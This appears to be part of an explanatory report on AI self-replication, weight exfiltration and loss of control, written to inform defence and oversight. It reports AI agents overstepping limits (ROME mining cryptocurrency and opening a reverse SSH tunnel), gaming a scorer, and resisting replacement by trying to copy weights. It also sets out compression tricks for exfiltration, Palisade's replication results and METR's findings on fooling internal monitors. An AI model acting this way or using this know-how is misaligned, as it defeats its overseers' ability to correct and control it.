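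The cap lengthens the correction window but doesn't prevent the copying, so it helps only if people notice the transfer and stop it in time. Suppose staff notice it as soon as it begins and then need 5 hours and 34 minutes to stop it, as long as OpenAI took from its alert to the first stops on 19 July. At 1 Gbit/s, the whole terabyte would be copied in less than half that time. At 100 Mbit/s, about a quarter would be copied before staff stopped the transfer, and at 10 Mbit/s, about 2.5%.

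A slow transfer doesn't help the developer if detection is even slower. Air and colleagues cite the security firm Mandiant's figure that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. At 10 Mbit/s, the copy would be complete about 18 hours before then. A developer should detect intrusions faster than the median company when it guards its most valuable files, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. Even if staff interrupt a copy at 90%, a second attempt has to send only the last tenth if the recipient keeps what arrived.

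Compression shortens the window much further. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied human attackers who smuggle weights out of a data centre over a network. The same arithmetic applies to a model that does this. They found that attackers could compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with minimal trade-offs, which would cut the transfer from months to days. Thieves can use compression that would be useless in normal service because they can take as long as they need to unpack the files afterwards, whereas a company that compresses a model to save money needs it to run quickly in its compressed form.

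To make copying 1 TB of weights take months, a developer would cap the outgoing speed at about 1 Mbit/s. At that speed, the uncompressed weights take 93 days to send, but they take just under six days if compressed 16 times and 22 hours if compressed 100 times. A developer that sets its cap by the full size of the weights therefore has far less time than it thinks. However, the sender must first compress the weights inside the data centre, which the developer can also try to detect.

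Brown and colleagues also tested three defences: making weights harder to compress, making them harder to find, and adding forensic watermarks that let investigators trace a stolen copy to its source. They thought all three were promising and recommended watermarks in particular as effective and cheap. However, investigators can only read a watermark on a copy they have already found.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

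Even if a developer discovers the transfer, traces the destination and has the copy deleted, it would still need to find out whether other copies exist.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. To examine whether governments could restrain AI development if they later decided to, he imagines a country that has trained a catastrophically dangerous model and then assures its rivals that it has deleted the model. He thinks the country might be unable to prove this even if it were true.

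Part of the difficulty is that ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights across many machines. Developers run many instances on different chips at once and regularly save *checkpoints*, which are snapshots of the weights at a given moment. Tamper-proof logs of the training would help, but they might miss weights extracted through a *side channel*, such as a chip's power consumption, which can reveal what the chip is processing. The cheater may also be the developer, which has far better access to the hardware than any outsider. Inspectors who arrive after training can watch for new copies, but they can't rule out that someone had already moved one elsewhere.

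Inspectors can prove that a copy of the weights exists by finding one, but to prove that none exists, they would have to search everywhere a terabyte could be stored, including portable drives.

Barnett sets a high standard of proof because he wants to satisfy a rival government that expects to be lied to. A developer that only wants to satisfy itself has an easier task, since it can trust its own logs at least as far as it trusts its staff and security. It may still miss things. The version of the model that OpenAI found ten days after its alert was in use inside the company, so it was occupying hardware and presumably leaving records. A file that nobody runs would be harder to find because it does neither.

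If nobody can confirm that the files are gone, the alternative is to monitor the computers that could run them. Barnett considers this the minimum response to a catastrophically dangerous model, but very hard to do because so few GPUs are needed. He concludes that it would be far easier never to train such a model. His argument doesn't show how likely a hidden copy is in a particular case. A careful developer with one short, well-recorded leak might reasonably think the chance is small but be unable to prove it.

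### Early experiments on copying

The first widely reported experiment came from Fudan University in China. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers took two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, connected them to tools for operating a computer, and told them to copy themselves. In ten trials, Meta's model produced a separate working copy 50% of the time and Alibaba's 90%. In one scenario, the model had to detect that it was about to be shut down and copy itself before that happened. In another, it had to set up its copy to make further copies. The models planned the steps themselves and dealt with obstacles, for instance by ending programs that got in the way or restarting the system.

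This paper was unreviewed and had few trials, and the models were following instructions. They also had no security to overcome, and neither did the model in a later study by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which the smaller Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time. According to Air and colleagues, the agent in that later study had direct access to the machine it was supposed to copy itself to. The studies are decent evidence that a model can install a copy of itself, which was not obvious at the time, but they don't test whether it can do so when someone is trying to contain it.

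RepliBench, a benchmark by Black and colleagues (2025), covers more of the route by dividing it up. It tests whether models can obtain resources, exfiltrate weights, install themselves on new computers and persist there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 50% on 15 of its 20 groups of tasks. The measure was *pass@10*, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. That is more generous than it looks. If a model had the same chance p of success on every attempt, it would reach 50% when

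1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 0.07

So a success rate of about 7% per attempt would be enough. Whether it is reasonable to allow ten attempts depends on the consequences of a failed one. An agent can try to install software ten times without anyone caring, but ten clumsy attempts to copy the weights would probably attract attention.

RepliBench also scores each task separately, so a model can do well on most of them and still never get through the whole sequence.

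### The Palisade experiment

Palisade tested the whole sequence together. In each run, Air and colleagues set up one machine with an agent and a set of model weights, and a second machine running a web application with a deliberate weakness. They gave the agent a single instruction to break into the second machine, obtain login details and install a working copy of the model there, along with the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. No human helped after that. The researchers counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments across the project.

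The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B's. The table shows the results against the first target.

| Model | Working copies / runs without a refusal | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
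| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The usual headline figures leave out the runs in which a model refused. That makes sense for measuring ability, but it matters a lot for some models, since Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time and GPT-5.4 56%. The refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task, so they are not much of a safeguard. With open-weight models, anyone can also train the refusals away.

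The most striking result is the increase across generations, from 6% for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Comparisons between the Qwen models and the others are less reliable because the set-ups differed. The Claude and GPT models did everything in one session, while the Qwen models had to hand over the copying to a second agent once they had broken in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 runs, but the second agent started in only 15 of them.

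Opus 4.6's 81% is the rate at which it broke into a vulnerable machine and installed someone else's model, whose files it already had. The experiment did not test whether it could reach Anthropic's copy of its own weights. The Qwen models did copy themselves, but they too found the weights on the machine where they were working. In a minority of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of transferring those files.

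Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make copies. Starting from machines that agents had already set up, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. The separate chain that took 2 hours and 41 minutes used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It started from one instruction, which each copy passed to the next. The researchers ended the chain after three steps, while the last copy was still working.

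One completed chain shows that such copying is possible, but it doesn't give a success rate. The percentages better indicate whether a chain would continue. If each attempt succeeds 6% of the time, a copy must attack about 17 machines on average to produce one successor. At 33%, it must attack about three. If copies attack fewer machines than this, their number stops growing unless the existing ones get more chances. A copying agent therefore needs a steady supply of suitable targets, and the experiment provided every target in advance.

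### How real networks differ

Palisade's targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection, and the login details were in places where real applications rarely keep them. Palisade also named the target in its instruction. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable machines on the internet with suitable GPUs, which they did not test.

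Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist who had no part in the study, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He told the Guardian, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that this was probably the first time a model had exploited weaknesses to copy itself to a new server, but that malware has copied itself for decades. He expected even moderate monitoring to make the outcome much less frightening. He thought an agent would be easy to detect because it would have to send 100 GB through a company's network after every break-in.

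Palisade is less confident about detection. Its agents moved about 119 GB each time, but they used several methods and the copies had different setups, so defenders would have no single pattern to search for. Companies that work with AI also routinely transfer large model files.

Both sides are probably right about different networks. A 100 GB transfer would stand out at an accountancy firm, but such a firm is unlikely to own the GPUs an agent would need. The machines that can run a large model tend to belong to organisations that routinely transfer models. Compression also weakens O'Reilly's argument. If the rates that Brown and colleagues found held for this model, 119 GB would shrink to between 1 and 8 GB. But none of this hides the first transfer out of a developer that has capped outgoing traffic and monitors it closely.

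The shortage of suitable hosts may also ease as smaller models improve. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether models could spread among household devices connected to the internet, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, which are often badly secured. According to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in, and stronger models completed it. The researchers had simplified the tests by removing some of the security steps.

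Anthropic said that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights could follow soon after. It expected these replicators to spread slowly. The forecast extrapolates from simplified tests, and a few months is little time to overcome the remaining difficulties. If it is right, though, the risk would extend to small open-weight models, and capping a laboratory's outgoing traffic would not stop them because their weights are already public.

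### Attempts and confirmed cases

Being able to copy weights is different from trying to copy them. Palisade's agents were following instructions, and Air and colleagues say they measured only ability.

In laboratory studies, some models have tried to copy their weights or replicate themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a system for managing groups of machines and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves.

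In each of these studies, the researchers built a situation that gave the model both a reason and an opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though the success rate it measured for replication rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. This is reassuring about how models behaved in those tests, but less so about agents with long and demanding goals, which could have a practical reason to keep themselves running without anyone suggesting it. The agents at Hugging Face had a demanding goal and plenty of access but did not copy their weights, perhaps because doing so would not have helped with the test.

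No public report confirms that a frontier model has copied its own weights out of its developer's control, and Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical on 9 October 2026. The lack of a confirmed case is much better evidence against many running copies than against a single idle one. Many running copies would need hardware, electricity and money, and at least some of their hosts would probably notice. An idle copy would need only a disk, and developers took months to find several of the year's break-ins even in transcripts they already had.

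## Running without the developer: computing power, money and resistance to shutdown

If an escaped copy of a model can't cover its running costs, it will stop when a rental company closes its account or the owner of a hijacked machine notices the extra load. To last, it would have to keep finding machines, earn money or steal access, repair its software, and replace copies at least as fast as people remove them.

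### What a model needs to keep itself running

METR set out most of these requirements in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Under its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, a system must be able to make money and improve itself without help, as well as get computing power and install copies of itself. METR gave freelance work and cybercrime as examples of ways to make money. Copies with surplus money could spend it on making more copies, running faster, or possibly training more advanced successors.

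METR's definition doesn't require the model to break out of its developer's control, because the weights might leak or be stolen, and people could then fine-tune the model to get better at these tasks. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, which are already outside the developer's control.

To keep running without its developer, an AI system would also need to resist removal. Barnett, citing METR's 2024 work, describes future systems that might acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He says releasing such systems would be "almost impossible" to reverse, but adds that some might spread widely and still be far from capable of large-scale harm.

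Models have improved unevenly at these tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes tests from 2023 in which GPT-4 and Claude could navigate websites to get computing resources, set up basic servers for running models, and persuade people to solve CAPTCHAs for them by claiming to have impaired vision. It estimated that full replication would require completing tasks that take people weeks. GPT-5 could then complete only about half of tasks that take people a little over two hours. That gap has since narrowed considerably. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. Palisade's agents could install working copies on machines they had broken into. The evidence on earning money and staying hidden is much weaker.

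A model would also need some reason to do this. Air and colleagues distinguish between people deliberately releasing a self-copying agent and an agent starting to copy itself on its own initiative. They think an agent acting on its own initiative faces additional barriers, and that current systems may not yet have any persistent motivation to replicate. They expect that people with few resources will be able to release a self-copying agent fairly soon. Someone who wants an agent to spread can give it money and a first machine, so the agent doesn't have to meet every requirement by itself.

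### The cost of a copy

At the rental price of the two-GPU machine in Palisade's experiment, running one copy around the clock would cost:

24 hours × $5 to $8 = $120 to $192 a day

That is about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. One of the smaller, single-GPU models would cost about $9,000 to $18,000. A copy has to earn more than its own cost to pay for another.

A competent freelance programmer could earn these sums, so they are not absurdly high. But an escaped copy would compete with legal copies of similar or better models, which customers can hire directly. It would also have trouble signing a contract or opening a bank account.

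Cryptocurrency lets an AI agent hold and spend money without a bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that an agent that can acquire cryptocurrency can, for practical purposes, acquire resources in general, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services. Some replication tests therefore check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. Setting up a wallet is easier, though, than getting the money to rent GPUs.

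So far, agents seem to be poor at making money. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. The $5,000 would have rented Palisade's two-GPU machine for 26 to 42 days, so the agent would have kept running longer by spending the money on rent than by trying to do business. In another experiment, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them as merchandise, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

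Four short runs are not much evidence, and many human businesses earn nothing in their first four days. Also, an agent that steals computing power doesn't need customers.

### Agents that took computing power without permission

An agent took computing power while a team at Alibaba was training ROME, an open-source model for coding and other work with tools. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), they found out early one morning when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal network resources.

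The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

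ROME was being trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. None of the tasks included or required mining, but the agent diverted some of the GPUs to it. In what the team considered the most striking case, the agent also opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts inside a network and lets someone outside control the machine, so a firewall that screens only incoming traffic won't stop it.

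This is a real example of an agent using computing power to try to make money without being told to, but the agent was far from supporting itself. The developer owned the GPUs, was paying for them and could end the training run. The team did not report that the agent had copied its weights. It also did not say how often the mining happened, how much it earned or who controlled the outside address. Without those details, it is hard to know whether the agent was actually pursuing money or reproducing something it had picked up from code.

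The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training. "Instrumental" usually describes a step towards some further goal, but mining cryptocurrency doesn't help fix a bug, so I would not treat the label as an explanation.

The first warning came from a general-purpose firewall, while the team's measures of training progress had shown nothing. If the agent had used the GPUs without sending unusual traffic, the firewall might have missed it.

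According to 80,000 Hours, testers told Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem using GPT-3.5 and gave it the password to an account, but the account had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the answers, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead. Developers commonly give agents a limited computing budget and reward them for finishing the task, so extra computing power is useful to an agent whatever the task.

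### METR's study of rogue deployments

An agent working inside an AI company could use the company's computing power without escaping. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether such agents could start a rogue deployment there and keep it going. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, along with information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

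METR organised its evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. On one programming task that METR had made hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* counts 44 incidents in METR's report in which agents acted against their users' intentions. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. At this stage, an agent would more likely start a rogue deployment to get extra resources for an assigned task.

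Some of the evidence on opportunity comes from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. He found that an agent could use employees' normal process for starting long cloud jobs to set up a small, unwatched operation, big enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. He could also disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could read his notes and brainstorming would have caught him almost immediately. Current models do most of their difficult reasoning in text that monitors can read, so they would find it much harder than he did to avoid being caught.

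Rein thought Anthropic's monitoring might easily miss any particular rogue action. But an agent would have to take many actions to achieve much, and he expected the company to catch it within days or at most weeks. By then it might have planted weaknesses for later use, but he expected staff to find and fix most of them. Access to the weights was more restricted. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve it, so an agent using one employee's permissions would need to persuade somebody else.

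The agents mainly lacked the means to expand an operation without being caught. They could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide this from casual inspection. To expand, an agent would have to keep its login details valid, create backups, communicate with them, and leave no inconsistencies across billing records, cloud logs and network monitoring. One bad mistake could expose the whole operation. In METR's tests, agents gave incoherent justifications and drew attention to their own sabotage. METR's researcher also wrote 32 strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying which ones would work.

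METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The 80,000 Hours summary drops the word "plausibly", which makes the first conclusion sound a bit more certain than it does in METR's wording.

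METR had unusual access and did not need the companies' approval to publish. But any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether others started and then left. Companies could also redact material, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. These limits give little reason to doubt the main finding, but they make the report less useful for judging any one company.

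The July attack on Hugging Face partly tested METR's reassuring finding. The attack grew out of an authorised evaluation, so it wasn't exactly a rogue deployment. The agents did not survive a determined shutdown, which fits the finding. However, the finding applies only after a company decides to investigate, and OpenAI was slow to do so.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026, but a second edition doesn't seem to have appeared yet. In November, METR published a separate investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, a finding about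 the agents of March 2026 goes out of date correspondingly sooner.

### When copies multiply faster than people remove them

If copies are running on many owners' machines, no single company can shut them all down. Whether they persist then depends on two rates. Let *b* be the average number of new copies that each running copy installs per day. Let *d* be the share of running copies that stop each day, because someone deletes them, the money runs out or the software breaks. Then:

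copies tomorrow = copies today × (1 + b − d)

The number of copies grows if *b* is larger than *d* and shrinks if *b* is smaller. Suppose there are 100 copies and each installs a new one every ten days on average, so *b* is 0.10 per day. The table compares two removal rates.

| Day | Copies if 5% stop each day | Copies if 15% stop each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 432 | 21 |
| 60 | 1,868 | 5 |
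| 90 | 8,073 | 1 |

I chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured either one outside a laboratory. Real growth would also slow as the copies used up the easy targets. But the example shows that people can eliminate the copies without catching them all at once, if they keep removing copies faster than new ones appear.

If 15% of copies are removed each day, a copy lasts about a week on average. If 5% are removed, it lasts 20 days. At the 6% success rate of Palisade's third step, a copy would have to make two or three attempts a day to replace itself at the higher removal rate, and fewer than one a day at the lower rate. An agent can make up for quick removal by attacking more machines, but this gives defenders more chances to notice it.

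The removal rate probably wouldn't stay constant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies better at avoiding detection, earning money or resisting interference will gradually replace the others. Suppose 90 of the 100 copies are easy to find and 15% of them stop each day, while the other ten are well hidden and only 5% of them stop each day. Each kind still produces more of its own kind at the same rate as before. After three weeks the total falls to about 58, so removal would appear to be working. By about day 46 the total is back above 100, and by day 90 there are more than 800 copies, nearly all of them well hidden.

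This kind of selection doesn't guarantee that copies will succeed. Many changes to a working program make it worse, and a small population can die out before a useful change occurs.

The model also counts only running copies. Weights stored on a disconnected disk add nothing to the total, but somebody could use them to start new copies after the total had reached zero.

### Copying prompts and copying weights

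An agent can reproduce without copying the model's weights. Besides the model, an agent consists largely of ordinary text, including a prompt that describes its role and aims and a memory file where it keeps notes. These files can be tiny, and a copy of the agent can run on a cheap computer because it sends its requests to the same commercial model as the original. To access that model, it needs only a paid account or a stolen access key.

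Such agents could spread much more easily than copies of a large model, but they all depend on the company that runs the model. If that company recognises the accounts they use, it can close them, and every copy that relies on those accounts stops at once. Nobody has to find the machines where the files are stored. In the population model, this raises *d* to nearly 100% for a day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a similar position because their model ran on OpenAI's computers throughout.

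The accounts may be hard to recognise because the agents' requests could look much like those of paying customers. An agent could also open new accounts or move to another provider, so companies would have to share what they know. As a last resort, it could run an open-weight model on hardware it had rented or hijacked. No model provider could then cut it off, and people would again have to find individual machines.

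Open-weight models have generally been weaker than the best commercial ones at long tasks, which gives a few large providers a good deal of control for now. This control will matter less as open-weight models improve. An agent also needs only a model good enough to keep it running, not the best one available.

### Shutting down an AI system everywhere

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered how a government could respond to an AI system that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examined three extreme measures that a country could in principle take quickly and by itself: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and a specialised AI system built to fight the rogue one. He told Vox that people discussing these scenarios "throw out these wild options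 as viable possibilities". According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), his study found that none of the three was reliable.

To create the pulse, a country would explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, releasing a burst of energy that damages electronics over a very large area. The pulse would hit hospitals, power grids and telephones as well as the AI system's computers. Deep News also reports a risk of nuclear retaliation, presumably because another country could mistake the explosion for an attack. The pulse might still not stop the AI system. Barnett points out that some data centres are shielded against such pulses, and a large model is more likely to be running in a data centre than on an unprotected home computer.

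A global internet shutdown would cut copies of an AI off from one another and from new targets. But the internet has no central switch, since its networks belong to many companies and governments, and Deep News reports that a complete shutdown would be nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences. Copies on local machines could keep running and spread again once the connection returned. The shutdown would also disrupt the communications people need to organise the response.

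The third option, which Vermeer calls "tool AI", is to build a system for the narrow job of finding and disabling the rogue one. It would have to get into the same machines, many of them owned by people who had not agreed to this, and keep up with an opponent that was adapting to it. Although this option sounds less destructive than the others, a tool that could do all this might cause serious damage if it made mistakes. If it could also spread and resist removal, people would have a second system to worry about.

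The first two measures are meant to remove nearly all the copies at once. If a government destroyed 99% of them and the rest resumed growing at 5% a day, as in the first example, they would return to their old number in about 94 days. Growth would probably be slower in practice, because the measures would have wrecked many of the computers and networks the copies relied on. But that damage would affect people too, and a government could hardly repeat it every three months.

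Officials would also have to decide what they were dealing with before ordering anything of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response to the president. The attackers that Hugging Face was trying to trace turned out to be part of a test, which the company running it could stop.

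### Amodei's botnet warning

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents with the same tendencies as those in the Hugging Face attack could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that an attacker controls together. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He made the forecast while arguing for a more cautious pace of AI development. It covers March to September 2027, so it's too early to check.

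IBTimes UK also reports that unnamed cybersecurity experts have questioned how realistic this is. They point to the internet's fragmented infrastructure and the resources an AI botnet would require.

The objection about resources is weaker than it seems, because a hijacked router or television doesn't have to run the model itself. A much smaller number of machines can run it and control the hijacked devices. But the botnet then depends on those machines. If they belong to a developer or a cloud company, switching them off would leave the botnet without the system directing it, although malicious software could remain on the hijacked devices, as ordinary malware often does.

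Fragmentation is a better objection to Amodei's literal claim about the entire internet than to the risk of serious damage, since banks, airlines and many other businesses depend on the same few providers. METR's findings from the spring also count against a persistent botnet, because the agents it studied were bad at the long, careful concealment that a botnet needs to persist. Amodei expects this to change within a year. METR also expected rapid improvement, though it did not predict anything on this scale.

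In November, outages affected Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible, though Mullin was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced the aviation problem to a router installation, JPMorgan reported a software bug, and Microsoft reported a shortage of network capacity. Shutting down networks because of that suspicion would have caused far more disruption than the faults did.

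## Interference with the systems used for oversight

An AI system that alters the records investigators rely on, or disables the controls people would use against it, may cause no visible harm at the time. But the next failure will be harder to notice, explain or stop, even if it comes from an unrelated fault. For example, investigators need records they can trust to trace an outage to a badly installed router. If nobody knows that a monitor is off, a failure it would have detected within an hour goes unnoticed until somebody sees the damage.

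*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method that treats a safe system as a working control loop. Logs and monitors are the loop's sensors, and a shutdown mechanism is one of its actuators, the parts that put decisions into effect. A false log misinforms staff, so they can follow every procedure correctly and still do the wrong thing. The paper quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" counts as loss of control even without other damage.

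### What each system lets people correct

People use logs to work out which agent caused a failure and what it changed. Without them, staff may be able to stop the harm but not know which backup predates it. A second copy of the log can provide this information if the system writes it as events happen and the agent can't alter it. A copy made after the agent alters the log reproduces the alterations. Records that somebody else keeps can also help. For example, cloud firewall records helped Alibaba's team trace its agent's cryptocurrency mining.

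When an AI disables a monitor, violations can go undetected. Once repaired, the monitor catches only later violations, so staff also have to run it over the logs from the period it missed, which they can do only if those logs survived. Staff can test a monitor by staging a harmless violation and checking whether the monitor raises an alert.

If a shutdown mechanism is broken, people can see the harm but not stop it. They will discover the fault when they try to use the mechanism, and by then they already need it to work. The remedy is a physical power cut-off of the kind Gruetzemacher proposes, and regular practice in using it.

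*Graders* are programs or models that score an AI system's work. If the system fools a grader during a test, people get a wrong idea of what the system can do, but they can correct this by scoring the saved answers again with a different grader. During training, the false scores also change the system. Fixing the grader doesn't remove what the system has learned, so the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the false scores and train again.

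The hardest case is interference with the data and code for a successor model. Developers usually deal with a bad model by training a better one, but the bad model may have helped to make the replacement. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warn that such a model could corrupt the training code, synthetic data, training environments or AI-based evaluators, and that the effects could compound and may be hard to detect. The paper is a guide to reporting risks and describes no case in which this has happened. However, developers' internal models often work with training infrastructure, safety tests and security controls, and outsiders may not know these models exist. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. To recover, a developer would need data and code whose origin it had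 recorded, or a model from before the interference began.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers faced a version of this problem decades ago with compilers. A compiler turns source code, which people write and read, into executable code, which a computer runs. A compiler is also a program, so people use an existing compiler to build the next one. Thompson (1984) explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a fault can pass from one compiler to the next without appearing in any source code.

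Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can include any amount of extra material and copy that too. He then showed that a compiler can retain something its source no longer contains. To make a compiler recognize a new symbol for a vertical tab, he wrote the tab's character code, 11, into the source and built the compiler. He could then delete the number from the source, because the built compiler already contained it and would put it into every later version.

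Finally, Thompson used the same method to hide a fault, adding two instructions to the compiler. One recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password he knew. The other recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both instructions again. After building this compiler, he could remove both from the source. A programmer reading the source would then find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would put both instructions back.

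Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He thought the same attack could work in other tools that handle programs, or in a processor's built-in instructions, where it would be even harder to find.

*Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes by thaliaarchi, reports that Thompson has confirmed carrying out the attack inside his organisation. A mistake in the hidden code made the compiler grow by one byte whenever it compiled itself. Colleagues noticed the growth and rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, which removed the hidden code without their knowing it was there. This account is second-hand, but there is firmer evidence of a related attack. In 2009 a virus called Win32.Induc infected copies of the Delphi compiler, which then infected every program they compiled.

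### Wheeler's comparison

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a defense that Henry Spencer sketched in a short post in 1998. The defense uses a second, independently built compiler to check the first.

Take the simple case of a compiler that supposedly built itself. Let *s* be its source code, *A* the suspected executable and *T* the second compiler. Write X(s) for what a compiler X produces from the source. The method has two builds and a comparison:

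B = T(s)

C = B(s)

Is C identical to A, bit for bit?

T translates the source in its own way, so B will not be identical to A. But if A contains nothing hidden, both are translations of the same source, so they should behave alike and produce the same output when given *s*. B produces C, and A produces another copy of itself, so C and A should match. If A contains something hidden that isn't in the source, C will lack it and won't match A.

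Rebuilding compiler A with itself is not enough to rule out corruption, because a corrupted compiler can reproduce itself perfectly. The second compiler provides a way to check A without relying on A alone. It can be slow, lack features or even contain malicious code, as long as none of this affects the builds. However, A must always produce the same output from the same input, and people need a comparison tool they can trust.

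Wheeler proved the method formally and tested it on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC. Another was a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted, and the method detected the corruption. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check the source for malicious code. If there is a mismatch, at least one assumption is false, but the cause may be an ordinary bug.

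### The condition for recovery

Wheeler's method works because the second compiler comes from outside the chain that the attacker controls. The same reasoning applies to other oversight tools. If a compromised tool builds or checks everything that comes after it, a test that depends only on those later tools can give the same result whether or not the compromise exists. To recover, people need a reference that the compromise never reached and grounds for believing it is clean. The reference must also work well enough to serve as a comparison or a new starting point.

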